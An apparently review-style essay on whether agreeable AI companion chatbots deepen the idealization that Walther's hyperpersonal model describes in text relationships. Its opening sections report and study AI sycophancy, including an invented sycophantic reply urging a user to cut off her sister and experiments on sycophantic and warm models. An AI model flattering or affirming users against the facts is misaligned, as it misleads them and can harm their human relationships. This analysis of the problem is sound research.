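# Does agreeable AI companionship intensify the idealization seen in mediated relationships?

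## What do idealization, AI companionship and sycophancy mean?

People who get to know each other through text can form a more flattering picture of one another than they would in person. Joseph Walther's 1996 hyperpersonal model is one explanation for this, and people may idealize chatbots too. For example, a woman who lives alone might tell a chatbot about her day every evening. It replies within seconds, at any hour, and nearly always takes her side. After a few months, she calls it the best listener she knows, feels that it understands her, and has begun to find her sister, who interrupts and argues, tiring. The chatbot's readiness to agree may have led her to idealize it more than she would a human correspondent. If so, a chatbot that sometimes disagreed might leave her with a more accurate view of both it and her sister.

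A mediated relationship is one that two parties carry on largely through a technology such as text messages rather than face to face. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or continuing emotional support, even if it wasn't sold for that purpose. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines a companion by the role it plays for the user, whatever its designer intended. The paper adds that the companion's care need only appear real to the user, and takes no position on whether it is real.

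There is good reason to define companions by use, which brings in general-purpose assistants. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 heavy users of two chatbots, Replika and ChatGPT, and interviewed 30. Replika's maker markets it as a companion and OpenAI markets ChatGPT mainly for tasks, but some people were confiding in ChatGPT and using Replika as a writing assistant.

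### How many people have an AI companion?

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. That must include at least three quarters of the companion users, so having no friends can't be why most of them used AI this way.

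Estimates of how many adults use AI companions depend heavily on how a companion user is defined. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) puts companion users at 27% of American adults who use the internet, but it counts anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. The most common purpose was entertainment, at 66%. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of adult internet users. The breadth of the definition affects the estimate far more than the margin of error, which Rainie and Husser (2026), in the methodology for *The Rise of AI Companions*, give as 3.68 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 companion users.

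### Three meanings of idealization

The woman in the example may be idealizing in three ways. She may have an idealized impression of the chatbot, she may credit it with more understanding than it has, and she may have raised her standards for people.

An idealized impression of a partner is more favourable than the available evidence, or fuller acquaintance, would support. To measure idealization, a researcher needs a rating and something to check it against. With two humans, the check might be a later meeting in person. With a chatbot, outsiders could read the same conversations and rate the same traits, or the user could rate them again after long use. High praise alone is weak evidence of idealization because it may be accurate. A respondent to the American survey called AI "endlessly patient and always polite", which is a fair description of most chatbots. In the Gallup study, almost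 half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, against 12% of those in Poland, but we can't tell from the ratings which group was nearer the truth.

Over-attribution of understanding means believing that an AI understands or cares more than its behaviour gives reason to believe. In the same American survey, 43% of companion users agreed that AI understands them as a person, and 36% that it cares about their well-being. To show that such a belief goes too far, someone would have to test the AI, for instance by giving the woman's chatbot the sister's account of a quarrel instead of the woman's own. If it supported the sister just as readily, its support for the woman would be poor evidence that it had understood the situation. Some people who tick "understands me" may also mean only that the replies are apt, which would not be a mistake.

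A user has raised standards when they judge human partners and friends against the attention and acceptance that an AI supplies. One interviewee in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, described treating the chatbot Grok as the perfect model and human beings as imperfect ones. In *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of Chinese women who use the AI boyfriend on the social app Soul, a participant said that if she could not find someone like him, she might rather not date at all. To measure raised standards, researchers need to ask users about other people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had people discuss a personal problem with a chatbot and then say how much effort it would take to make a friend, partner or relative understand it.

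These three can occur separately, so evidence for one is not evidence for another. Many of the people Manoli and colleagues interviewed were deeply attached to their chatbots while denying that they had "real" human qualities. These people may have had a glowing impression of their chatbots without any over-attribution. The women on Soul reported that the AI boyfriend sometimes forgot who they were, which damaged their impression of him, yet some of them still expected more of men afterwards. Raised standards need not involve a false belief either. A person can correctly notice that a chatbot is available at three in the morning and a sister usually is not, and become less content with the sister.

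Some survey questions also mix the meanings. In the American survey, 39% of companion users agreed that AI understands them better than most people do. A person might agree either because they think highly of the AI or because they feel poorly understood by other people.

### Sycophancy, warmth and friction

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's views, actions or feelings when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. Much of what makes a chatbot pleasant company is not sycophancy. Suppose the woman writes that her sister forgot her birthday, that this proves her sister has never cared about her, and that she will not speak to her again. Earlier that week, she mentioned that her sister's son was in hospital. The invented replies below differ in what they affirm.

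| Kind of reply | Example | What it affirms |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | "That sounds like a lonely evening. I'm sorry." | That she is sad, which she is |
| Politeness | "Thank you for telling me. May I ask about one part of it?" | Nothing about the sister |
| Justified agreement | "You're right that she forgot, and it makes sense that it hurt." | What the facts support |
| Sycophancy | "She has never cared about you. You're right to cut her off." | A conclusion that the hospital stay puts in doubt |

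*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for sorting these replies. A reply is sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of herself, the reply moves towards it, and the reply becomes less truthful or less independent in its judgment as a result, for example by leaving a premise unexamined or an alternative unmentioned. The last reply in the table meets all three conditions, because it adopts her conclusion and leaves out the hospital. The warm reply does not, because it can acknowledge her sadness without being any less truthful. Li, Barry and colleagues have tried the test on only 48 items so far, and raters would probably agree less easily about real conversations than about a tidy example.

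*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes informational sycophancy (going along with a false statement) from cognitive sycophancy (endorsing a judgment without examining it) and affective sycophancy (echoing an emotion excessively or uncritically). The woman's case is mostly cognitive, and if the chatbot also stoked her anger, it would be affective as well. The last two probably matter more for companionship, because people seldom confide in a friend about questions of fact. Human flattery also often happens in front of colleagues or friends who may notice and disapprove, as Du and colleagues point out, while a private chat has no such audience.

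A model can praise a user sycophantically without agreeing sycophantically, and vice versa. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give an example of both: a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and gives 5 as the answer. To see whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, the researchers compared a model's internal activity with and without each behaviour and took the average difference as a direction. Adding more of the direction for agreement with false claims made that agreement more common but barely changed praise or agreement with true claims. Training a companion to stop endorsing mistakes might therefore leave its compliments intact. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) similarly points out that two models with the same sycophancy score can fail for different reasons and need different remedies.

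Warmth is a friendly and caring manner. It is compatible with honesty, but models do not always combine the two. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) measured warmth by how much more likely a text was to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said". They rewrote several thousand chatbot replies in a warmer style with the same content and trained five models on the result. When users stated a false belief, the warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. Two models trained on a cold style showed no comparable decline. The models date from 2024, so the size of the gap may not hold today, but the result is a good reason to measure warmth and sycophancy separately.

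Friction is anything in an AI's behaviour or product design that adds effort to an interaction, such as disagreement, limits or reminders. Removing sycophancy usually adds some friction, because honest replies are sometimes unwelcome. But adding friction does not necessarily remove sycophancy. For example, a companion that shuts off after an hour may still flatter its user until then.

### Where a chatbot gets its manner

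A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of human writing, which lets it write in almost any tone. Developers then have people compare possible replies and train the model to make the preferred kind more likely. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, this step can encourage sycophancy. Finally, the company running the chatbot usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation. The prompt may give the chatbot a name, a personality and rules about when to object.

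Some users also adjust how their companion behaves. In the American survey, 28% of companion users had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, and 16% had customized its personality. Two people using the same underlying model may therefore have companions that behave quite differently, for example in whether they argue with the user.

### Associations, experiments and effect sizes

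Much of the evidence on AI companions comes from surveys, which show correlations. In the Gallup study, people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. The researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI companionship changes their social lives, or other circumstances explain the link. A larger sample would not settle this, because the same link would appear under any of these explanations.

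A randomized experiment deals with this by assigning people to groups by chance. In Guingrich (2025), *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 183 people spent ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. Random assignment tends to even out the two groups in loneliness, age and everything else, so a sizeable difference at the end would suggest that the chatbot caused it. The study found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships, meaning that any overall difference was no larger than chance alone could readily produce.

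Experiments can also isolate one feature of a chatbot. In their 2026 study, Ibrahim and colleagues gave people a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one, with the same instructions on tone and style and different instructions on how to respond to the user's views. After three weeks the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, and the neutral group at 5.70. Whether 0.19 of a point is a lot depends on how widely people's answers vary. Cohen's d takes account of this by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread:

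d = (5.70 − 5.51) / 0.95 = 0.20

The 0.95 is the spread that their reported d of 0.20 implies. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the neutral group will be more satisfied than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. In another of their experiments, people rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one on esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of their strengths. The d was 0.73, which means a random rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the neutral one about 70% of the time.

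Effect sizes also help interpret null results. A simple comparison of two groups of about 90 people would detect a true effect size of 0.2 only about one time in four. Guingrich's experiment is therefore decent evidence that ten minutes a day doesn't have a large effect, but only weak evidence against a small one.

Guingrich also found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. The experiment randomized who talked to the chatbot but not who found it humanlike, and people with a stronger wish for social connection were more likely to find it so. This association therefore needs the same caution as Gallup's.

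## How does text lead people to idealize each other?

Walther published the hyperpersonal model as a reply to theories that treated text as an impersonal medium. The best known was social presence theory, which Short, Williams and Christie set out in 1976 in work on teleconferencing. As Walther and Burgoon (1992) summarize it, social presence is how aware people are of the other person in an interaction and of their relationship. The theory holds that this awareness drops when a medium carries fewer signals such as facial expression, posture and tone of voice. In the 1980s, other researchers argued that people who lacked these signals would also stop seeing each other as individuals and become self-absorbed and belligerent.

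Early experiments often seemed to support this. In *Theories of Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations*, Walther attributes much of that result to their design. They tended to give strangers the same short time to talk or to type, and typing is slower, so the people who typed had learned less about each other when the researchers took their measurements. In 1992 he had proposed a theory called social information processing, which holds that people who want to get on will put into words what they would otherwise show in their face or voice, and that their impressions will catch up if they have enough time.

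Walther, Loh and Granka later tested part of the idea by privately telling one member of each pair to act more or less friendly. In person, partners judged friendliness mainly by voice, and word choice made no significant difference. In online chat, word choice affected their judgments as much as voice and gesture had in person.

That would let text match talk. The hyperpersonal model is an attempt to explain how text could surpass it, based on four parts: what the reader does, what the writer does, what the channel allows, and the feedback between the two people. An invented exchange can show how these fit together. Hannah posts on a gardening forum that blight has killed her tomatoes. A stranger, Marcus, replies, "Same here, every plant. I've sown again out of pure stubbornness. How are you bearing up?"

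### The reader fills the gaps

Hannah can judge Marcus only by a joke he made at his own expense and a kind question. She doesn't know how he treats his family, or whether he is always like this. According to the model, she fills these gaps with favourable guesses because the first clues were good. She thinks he is probably patient and probably kind to everyone.

Tang, Chu and colleagues, in *To thine communication partner be true*, explain this through schemas, the mental outlines of types of people that everyone builds from experience. A reader matches a few cues to an outline and uses it to fill in the rest of the person. The 1996 version of the model emphasized group membership. People who cannot see each other but know they belong to the same group tend to overestimate how alike they are. Walther has since added personality stereotypes and a vague resemblance to someone the reader already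 knows. Hannah might think well of Marcus because he is a fellow gardener, or because he writes like her favourite uncle.

The same habit can work against a writer whose first clues are bad. Online daters told Ellison, Heino and Gibbs that they judged people's character by their spelling mistakes and the time of day their messages arrived. *Does recent research evidence support the hyperpersonal model of online impression management?* (Scott and Fullwood, 2020) cites experiments in which textspeak made writers seem less intelligent, competent and employable. So the hyperpersonal model predicts that text leads readers to idealize a writer only when the first clues are good.

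A 2011 experiment by Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock, which Walther describes, tested the reader's role in idealization. Each participant talked, in person or by online chat, with a confederate who was secretly working for the researchers. The confederate revealed several personal things in half of the conversations and none in the other half. Participants who read the disclosures in chat felt closer to the confederate than those who heard them in person. They were also more likely to explain the disclosures by something about the relationship, rather than by the medium or the confederate's personality. In the statistical analysis, this difference in explanations accounted for all of the extra closeness.

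The confederates had opened up because the researchers told them to. Both groups were therefore wrong about the reason, but the people using chat more often chose an explanation that flattered the relationship. If Marcus mentions his divorce, for example, Hannah may conclude that he trusts her, when in fact he tells everyone. The researchers randomized the medium and the disclosures but could not randomize participants' explanations, so some participants may have felt close first and found a warm explanation afterwards.

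Tang and colleagues provide weaker support. They had 173 students in Singapore either view a person's profile or view it and then have a short text conversation. Those who had the conversation liked the person more and found them more authentic. This fits the idea that idealization grows as people write to each other, but those students also knew more about the person and may have found good reasons to like them.

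### The writer chooses what to show

Hannah replies that she is sowing again too, but doesn't mention that she shouted at the neighbour whose plants she blames for the blight. This is selective self-presentation, which everyone does to some extent in person. But text also leaves out most of what Hannah would reveal unintentionally face to face, such as a habit of interrupting or an impatient glance at the clock.

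She has not lied, although some people do. Walther cites research in which most online daters misstated their age, weight or height. They may have done so to get more dates, since in another study he cites, honest profiles brought daters fewer dates than boastful or deceptive ones.

Writers also choose how to react to what the other person says, including whether to agree. Walther, Van Der Heide and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Interpersonal Goals on Inadvertent Intrapersonal Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication*, studied this with pairs who chatted online about hamburgers. Beforehand, the researchers asked one member of each pair, the actor, to make the other like or dislike them. Partners liked the actors who sought to be liked more than those who sought to be disliked. This difference was associated with how much the actor agreed or disagreed with them, and with whether the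 actor shared their opinion of their favourite hamburger. Walther concludes that people make themselves likeable less by declaring affection than by going along with others' views of things in the world. The actors also influenced themselves, as those who wanted to be liked tended to end up closer to their partner's opinion.

This experiment bears more directly on agreeableness than any other on the model, but the researchers assigned the goal of being liked, not the amount of agreement, so friendly actors may also have made themselves likable in other ways. The experiment also had no group that met in person, so it can't show that agreement works better in text than face to face. Accommodating someone can also make them like you less. Scott and Fullwood cite a study of online conversations in which more powerful people made a worse impression because they adapted their wording to less powerful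 partners.

It is less certain whether text makes people reveal more about themselves. In experiments with strangers, personal questions and disclosures often make up a larger share of what people write than of what they say in person. But Scott and Fullwood's review includes two meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results), one of which found no difference between text and meeting in person, while the other found more disclosure in person. The second covered many existing relationships and several media, neither of which the model was designed to explain.

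### The channel gives people time to edit

Hannah writes her reply after supper. She types a bitter line about people who don't burn their infected plants, rereads it and deletes it. She would probably have said it if she had been standing beside Marcus. Nobody on a forum notices a pause of several minutes that would have been odd in person. She can also focus more on her wording because she doesn't have to watch Marcus's face or control her own.

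Walther (2007), in *Selective self-presentation in computer-mediated communication*, looked for this kind of editing directly. He led college students to believe they were joining an online discussion with a distinguished professor, a high school student from another state, or another college student. He recorded their messages as they typed, counted the deletions, backspaces and insertions, and had raters judge how affectionate the messages were. Other people rated how desirable each partner would be. In general, students edited more when the partner was more desirable, and raters judged messages with more editing to be more affectionate.

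Some of Walther's other predictions failed, and he describes the results as partial support. Students did not spend longer writing to the desirable partners or report being more mindful when writing to them. The least desirable of the three partners was the high school student, who was described as a loner. Yet men who thought they were writing to a male high school student edited more and wrote more warmly than men writing to a male student their own age or a male professor. Walther suggests that they were overcompensating for a conversation they expected to be awkward. People may polish their messages either to impress someone or to get through an unpromising encounter.

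The students in this study wrote opening messages to people who did not exist, so the study shows that writers made an effort, not that readers idealized them. It also didn't compare written messages with spoken ones. An experiment by Duthler, which Scott and Fullwood describe, partly fills that gap. Independent judges found students' requests for a meeting with a professor more polite in emails than in voicemails. That fits the editing account, though nervous voices may also have made some voicemails sound less polite.

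Walther's original account included a claim about delay that has held up less well than the rest. He argued that people working together in real time feel pressure to stick to the task, while people who can reply when it suits them have room to be sociable. Observers soon found plenty of sociability in real-time chat. Peña and Hancock found that players of an online sword-fighting game made more social and emotional remarks than remarks about the game, including during duels. The chance to edit probably matters more than the delay, and most real-time chat allows editing because the other person sees nothing until the writer presses send.

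### Feedback magnifies the impression

Marcus reads the polished reply and tells Hannah that she must be the calmest gardener on the forum. She is pleased, and her next message is calmer still. Marcus takes this as more evidence for his opinion of her, and he writes more warmly too, which supports her opinion of him. In the model, this loop strengthens the effects of gap-filling, selection and editing.

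Walther took the mechanism from research on behavioural confirmation, where one person's expectation of another leads the other to act in line with it. The classic demonstration is a 1977 telephone study by Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid. Before the call, each man saw a photograph of an attractive or unattractive woman who was supposedly his partner. His actual partner was a different woman, chosen at random. The men's expectations affected how involved they were in the conversation. Raters who listened to recordings judged the women's personalities differently depending on which photograph the man had seen. Because the pairing was random, the difference must have come mainly from how the men treated the women.

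An expectation that confirms itself in this way becomes partly accurate, at least while the conversation lasts. If Hannah is calmer when she writes to Marcus, he is right about how she behaves with him. He is idealizing her only if he assumes she is equally calm with her neighbour.

Hannah's own messages may also influence her feelings. Walther suggested two ways this could happen, both as hypotheses that still needed testing. First, people tend to like those they have confided in, so someone who reveals a lot in text may grow fond of the reader partly for that reason. Second, typing a conversation takes several times as long as speaking it. If four hours feel like one, Hannah may conclude that she enjoyed Marcus's company.

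### Do people come to believe their own self-presentation?

Writers may also start to see themselves the way they have presented themselves. *An Explication of Identity Shift Theory* (Carr, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes identity shift as a change in the self that results from deliberately presenting oneself a particular way through a medium.

Gonzales and Hancock (2008), in *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments*, first demonstrated identity shift with 76 students. They asked each student to answer four questions on topics such as friends and family holidays, using true examples from their own lives to come across as either an introvert or an extravert. Half of the students wrote in a private document and half on a public blog. Afterwards the students rated their real personality on a scale from 10 (highly introverted) to 110 (highly extraverted). Among the bloggers, those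 who had played introverts averaged 63 and those who had played extraverts averaged 77, a Cohen's d of roughly 0.7. Among the private writers, the introverts averaged 81 and the extraverts 71, a difference small enough to be chance. Gonzales and Hancock concluded that people feel committed to what they have said about themselves in public.

Nobody replied to those blog posts, so selective self-presentation alone seemed to be enough. *The Effect of Feedback on Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Walther, Liang and colleagues, 2011) repeated the experiment with 212 students and gave half of them feedback. In the feedback group, bloggers received a comment, supposedly from a graduate student, that confirmed the personality they had portrayed. Those who wrote privately received a similar verdict from what they believed was a personality-analysis program, but the researchers had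 written all of the feedback in advance. The table gives the students' average ratings of their own extraversion on an 11-point scale.

| Where they wrote | Feedback | Played an introvert | Played an extravert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public blog | No | 8.50 | 8.62 | 0.12 |
| Public blog | Yes | 7.88 | 8.83 | 0.95 |
| Private form | No | 7.94 | 8.58 | 0.64 |
| Private form | Yes | 7.49 | 8.69 | 1.20 |

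In both settings, feedback widened the gap between the students who had played introverts and those who had played extraverts. This is good evidence that two parts of the model, self-presentation and feedback, have a larger effect together than self-presentation has alone. The effect was modest, and the combination of role and feedback explained about 4% of the variation in how extraverted the students said they were. A human audience doesn't seem necessary, because the program's feedback also had an effect, and students who received it did not feel that their writing was more public than students who didn't receive it.

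The first row fits poorly with the original finding. It comes closest to what Gonzales and Hancock's bloggers did, yet the gap is 0.12 of a point, while theirs was equivalent to 1.34 on the same scale. With about 27 students in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Another possible reason is that Gonzales and Hancock had asked only their bloggers to begin by giving their name, age, hometown and dormitory. Walther and colleagues left that step out because it made it impossible to tell whether the blog or the self-identification had caused the shift. If self-identification contributed, Hannah might be more likely to come to see herself as calm if she posts under her own name than if she uses a nickname.

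The feedback in this experiment was also unlike a conversation, because each student received one fixed message and did not reply. Students who believed that a graduate student or software had analysed their writing may have accepted the feedback as an expert's opinion, whereas Hannah would be responding to the warmth of someone she likes. Feedback also changed how students saw themselves more if they had played introverts than if they had played extraverts. This shows that feedback can change people's view of themselves, but not that it makes that view more flattering.

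Identity shift may also depend on the medium. In a later experiment, Jorge Peña and others had 228 students play an extravert or an introvert while answering questions in a virtual-reality classroom. The effect may be absent there, as the title of PsyPost's *The identity shift effect may not extend to virtual reality environments* (2020) suggests.

### When expectations fade

If feedback always magnified first impressions, a false expectation should grow stronger as two people write to each other. In 2005, Epley and Kruger gave interviewers a false profile of the person they were about to question. The false impression survived in text but faded in speech. However, the text interviewers received typed copies of answers that someone else had given aloud, so they had no real conversation in which the other person could adapt their words to the medium.

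Walther, DeAndrea and Tong (2010), in *Computer-Mediated Communication Versus Vocal Communication and the Attenuation of Pre-Interaction Impressions*, repeated the experiment with real conversations. Of their 57 participants, 19 were men who each answered questions twice, once by voice and once by online chat, with a different interviewer each time. Some interviewers saw a profile of a physics and philosophy student with excellent grades, and others saw one of a hospitality student with poor grades whose proudest achievement was in football. Neither profile described the man being interviewed. Afterwards the interviewers rated the men's intelligence out of 7.

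In chat, the supposedly brilliant men averaged 5.50 and the supposedly dim ones 4.67, compared with 4.88 and 4.52 by voice. The men with the unflattering profile scored no lower in chat than by voice, which counts against Epley and Kruger. Those with the flattering profile scored higher in chat, as the hyperpersonal model would predict. Because the researchers knew that the profiles were false, this comparison comes closer than most of the experiments to measuring idealization. But it compares only 8 interviewers with 11, so although the gap in chat gives a d of about 1, the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to nearly 2.

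The more messages the men wrote in chat, the further the interviewers' ratings lay from the false profile, with a correlation of 0.55. There was almost no such link in voice conversations. Good impressions got worse and bad ones improved, so more conversation seemed to correct first impressions instead of magnifying them. Men who wrote a lot may have differed in other ways from men who wrote little, and there were only 19 chats. Still, social information processing predicts this result, which is a problem for any simple version of the feedback loop. A second experiment, on extraversion, had 48 participants but was largely inconclusive, because interviewees seemed more outgoing in whichever medium they used second.

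Both processes could be real. The interviewees had every reason to show what they were like, and the interviewers had no stake in keeping their first opinion. Hannah and Marcus each enjoy the other's good opinion and have little reason to disturb it, so their messages may contain less that would correct it. None of the experiments on the separate parts has tested whether this difference determines if first impressions are corrected or magnified.

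### How much of the model have researchers tested?

The evidence is strongest for the writer's side, where experiments with quite different tasks agree that people tailor and edit what they send. Fewer studies have directly tested the reader's side, and researchers paid little formal attention to feedback before 2011. Scott and Fullwood's summary of the model reflects this imbalance. The principles they list are greater control, delay, physical distance and spare attention, which all help a writer make a good impression, but they leave out the reader's idealization and the feedback between the two people.

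Researchers have rarely tested the loop as a whole. When Walther and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2011, they cited only one earlier study, from 2001, that had examined more than one part at a time. Their own experiment combined two parts, and they noted that no one had yet varied all four at once. That would take 16 groups of people, one for each combination of parts present or absent, and the people would have to write to each other long enough for a loop to form. Until someone does this, we can't tell whether the four parts magnify one another or just occur together.

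Twenty-five years after the model appeared, Walther and Whitty (2020), in *Language, Psychology, and New New Media*, revised its scope more than its mechanism. They kept its four elements: how people read messages, present themselves, compose messages and reinforce each other. Walther designed the model for the text-only internet of the 1990s, but much online contact now includes photographs, video and comments from other people. Walther and Whitty list situations that still meet the original assumptions, loosen some of those assumptions, and extend the principles to social media that mix text with other forms. Scott and Fullwood are more doubtful about applying the model to such settings, because readers there can often check a writer's claims against other information.

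Walther and Whitty also apply the model to online romance scams, in which a criminal courts someone under a false identity to get money. The scammer chooses every detail of that identity and can take as long as they like over each message. The victim imagines the rest, and the scammer rewards the victim's affection with more affection. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because they are not randomized experiments. They do suggest that a victim can idealize a scammer who does not idealize them, provided that the replies keep coming and keep matching what the victim imagines.

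## How strong is the idealization in human relationships, and does it last?

If the hyperpersonal model is right, people who get to know each other through text should like each other more than people who start out face to face. If the extra liking is idealization, some of it should disappear once they meet in person. The evidence for the first prediction comes mostly from experiments with strangers, and the evidence for the second comes mostly from online daters and long-distance couples.

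### Do strangers like each other more through text?

The most favourable result comes from a speed-dating experiment by Antheunis, Schouten and Walther, in which 39 people had brief conversations with several possible dates, for a total of 95 pairings. The researchers randomly assigned people to have their first conversations by text or video, and each pair then met in person. The text users reported more social attraction (roughly, wanting someone as a friend), and still did after meeting in person. Romantic attraction fell after the meeting.

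Each participant rated about five partners on average, so a few people who liked everybody could have swayed the result. The researchers also compared text only with video, not with meeting in person from the start. And the advantage of text appeared among women, according to Sumner, Ramirez and Herrera (2024), in *Should we meet in person or on Facetime?*

An earlier experiment did include a group that met in person. Antheunis, Valkenburg and Peter (2007), in *Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Attraction*, asked 81 pairs of students, each a man and a woman who had never met, to get to know each other. Each pair talked by text, by text with a webcam picture, or in person. The online pairs had 24 minutes and the in-person pairs had 12, which roughly allows for slower typing. The medium explained only about 3% of the variation in how much people liked their partners, an amount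 that chance alone could produce.

The researchers did find an indirect effect. Compared with people who met in person, text users said that their partners asked them more questions and revealed more, and the people who said this also liked their partners more. Scott and Fullwood count this in the model's favour, but the support is weak. The test statistic for an indirect effect usually has to reach 1.96. The two in this study reached 1.81 and 1.70, and they passed only because the researchers used a threshold of 0.97, which some methodologists recommend. People also reported on the questions and disclosures after the conversation, so those who had enjoyed it may have remembered their partners as more curious and open. If the indirect effect is real, something else about text must have reduced liking, because overall the text pairs liked each other no more than the other pairs did.

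Susan Sprecher's experiments with strangers are stronger evidence against the model. In one, which Scott and Fullwood describe, pairs talked first by text, audio, video or in person, and then all talked by video. The text pairs liked each other less than the other pairs after the first conversation but caught up after the second. An experiment by Sprecher and Hampton had a similar result. Sprecher (2021) then had some pairs start with text and others start in person before switching. Those who began with text felt more positive about each other once they met, though meeting should have lowered their opinions if text had inflated them. Those who moved from meeting to text liked each other no more than before and enjoyed the second conversation less.

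The results of the largest of these experiments also favoured meeting in person. In *Not such fast friends?*, Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2025) gave 286 pairs of students 36 minutes to talk, either in person or by text message. About half of the conversations followed a list of increasingly personal topics, and the rest were small talk. The table gives the average ratings.

| Conversation | Own disclosure (1–9) | Partner's responsiveness (1–5) | Closeness (1–7) |
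|---|---|---|---|
| In person, personal topics | 6.81 | 4.16 | 3.25 |
| In person, small talk | 5.04 | 3.86 | 2.74 |
| Text, personal topics | 5.43 | 3.87 | 2.89 |
| Text, small talk | 4.28 | 3.61 | 2.48 |

Meeting in person made people feel closer than texting did, with a Cohen's d of about 0.3, and discussing personal topics instead of making small talk had a somewhat larger effect of about 0.4. People felt closest when they discussed personal topics in person, but those who texted about personal topics still felt slightly closer than those who made small talk face to face.

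Two features of the experiment put text at a disadvantage. Leckfor and colleagues deliberately gave everyone the same 36 minutes so they could compare the channels over equal time, although they note that typing on a phone can take up to three times as long as speaking. The students had also seen each other in a waiting room beforehand, which left the text users less to imagine. But more time doesn't reliably make up for these disadvantages. In Sprecher's experiments, the text pairs had between 20% and 67% longer and still liked each other less. Leckfor and colleagues list three experiments with strangers that favoured text and seven that favoured meeting in person, though Sprecher ran three of the seven.

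The two meta-analyses of self-disclosure mentioned earlier disagree less than they seem to. Kim and Dindia pooled 11 studies and found no real difference, with a d of 0.07. Ruppel, Gross and colleagues (2017), in *Reflecting on Connecting*, pooled 25 and found a correlation of 0.21 in favour of meeting in person, equivalent to a d of about 0.4. But Leckfor and colleagues point out that the correlation in the experiments alone was 0.04, or a d of less than 0.1. Most of the gap therefore comes from surveys, where people may see more of the friends they confide in. Neither analysis gives much reason to think that text by itself makes people open up.

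These experiments suggest that text does not usually make strangers like each other more in their first half hour. But Hannah could like Marcus only moderately and still idealize him, thinking he is kinder than he is. She would need to learn more about him to find out, so first meetings are a better test of idealization.

### What happens when people meet after weeks online?

Two experiments varied how long people worked together online before they met. In the first (Ramirez and Zhang, 2007), partners who stayed online throughout reported the most intimacy and social attraction. Meeting early slightly improved the relationship, and meeting late harmed it by a larger amount. *When Online Meets Offline* (Ramirez and Wang, 2008), which shares its main title with the 2007 paper, examined how people judged what they learned about their partner by meeting. Those who met after a short time online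 judged it positively and felt more certain about their partner, while those who met after a long time judged it negatively and felt less certain.

The model would predict this if idealization takes time to build. That may also help explain why Sprecher found the opposite, since her pairs had known each other for less than an hour and may not have had time to form an inflated impression.

Online daters show a similar pattern. *When Online Dating Partners Meet Offline* (Ramirez, Sumner and colleagues, 2015) used a national survey to compare how much daters had communicated online with how their first meeting went. A certain amount of contact went with warmer meetings and better hopes for the relationship, but past a tipping point, more contact went with worse meetings and lower hopes. However, the daters were reporting from memory and had chosen when to meet, so those who put off a meeting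 for weeks may have had doubts all along.

Sumner and colleagues asked 298 online daters about the first time they saw and heard a match live, in person or by video, and measured surprise separately from disappointment. The average wait was just under 13 days. Beyond a certain point, the longer people had waited, the less the other person's looks and behaviour matched what they expected, but people who had waited longer did not rate the other person any worse. The average rating was about 5.5 out of 7 for both looks and behaviour, so the typical first meeting was not a letdown. Waiting time also mattered little to surprise. Combined with photographs, phone calls and the choice of video or a meeting, it explained only about 5% of the variation. The survey left out people who lost interest before meeting, and some of them may have been the most disillusioned.

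Surveying the same people before and after they meet is a stronger design. For Sharabi and Caughlin's *What predicts first date success?* (2017), 186 online daters answered questions before a first date, and 94 of them answered again afterward. Sumner and colleagues report that attraction fell after the date. This fits idealization, but attraction would probably fall somewhat even if text had no effect. Suppose Hannah writes to ten men and agrees to meet the one who impresses her most. He is probably better than average, but he was probably also lucky, perhaps because she read his messages in a good mood. He is unlikely to be as lucky on the date, so she will probably find him less impressive. The same would happen if she chose among ten men her friends had described. To isolate the effect of text, researchers would need a comparison group that chose its dates in some other way.

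Surveys of established couples provide even less evidence about idealization. Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2025), in *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*, compared couples in 50 countries by how they had met. Those who had met online reported lower satisfaction and love, but Dolan (2025), in *Couples who meet offline tend to have more satisfying relationships*, describes the difference as slight. Fading idealization could be one cause. But people who meet online may also differ in age, circumstances or how long they have been together, and many of them will have known each other only briefly before their first date.

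### Do long-distance couples idealize each other?

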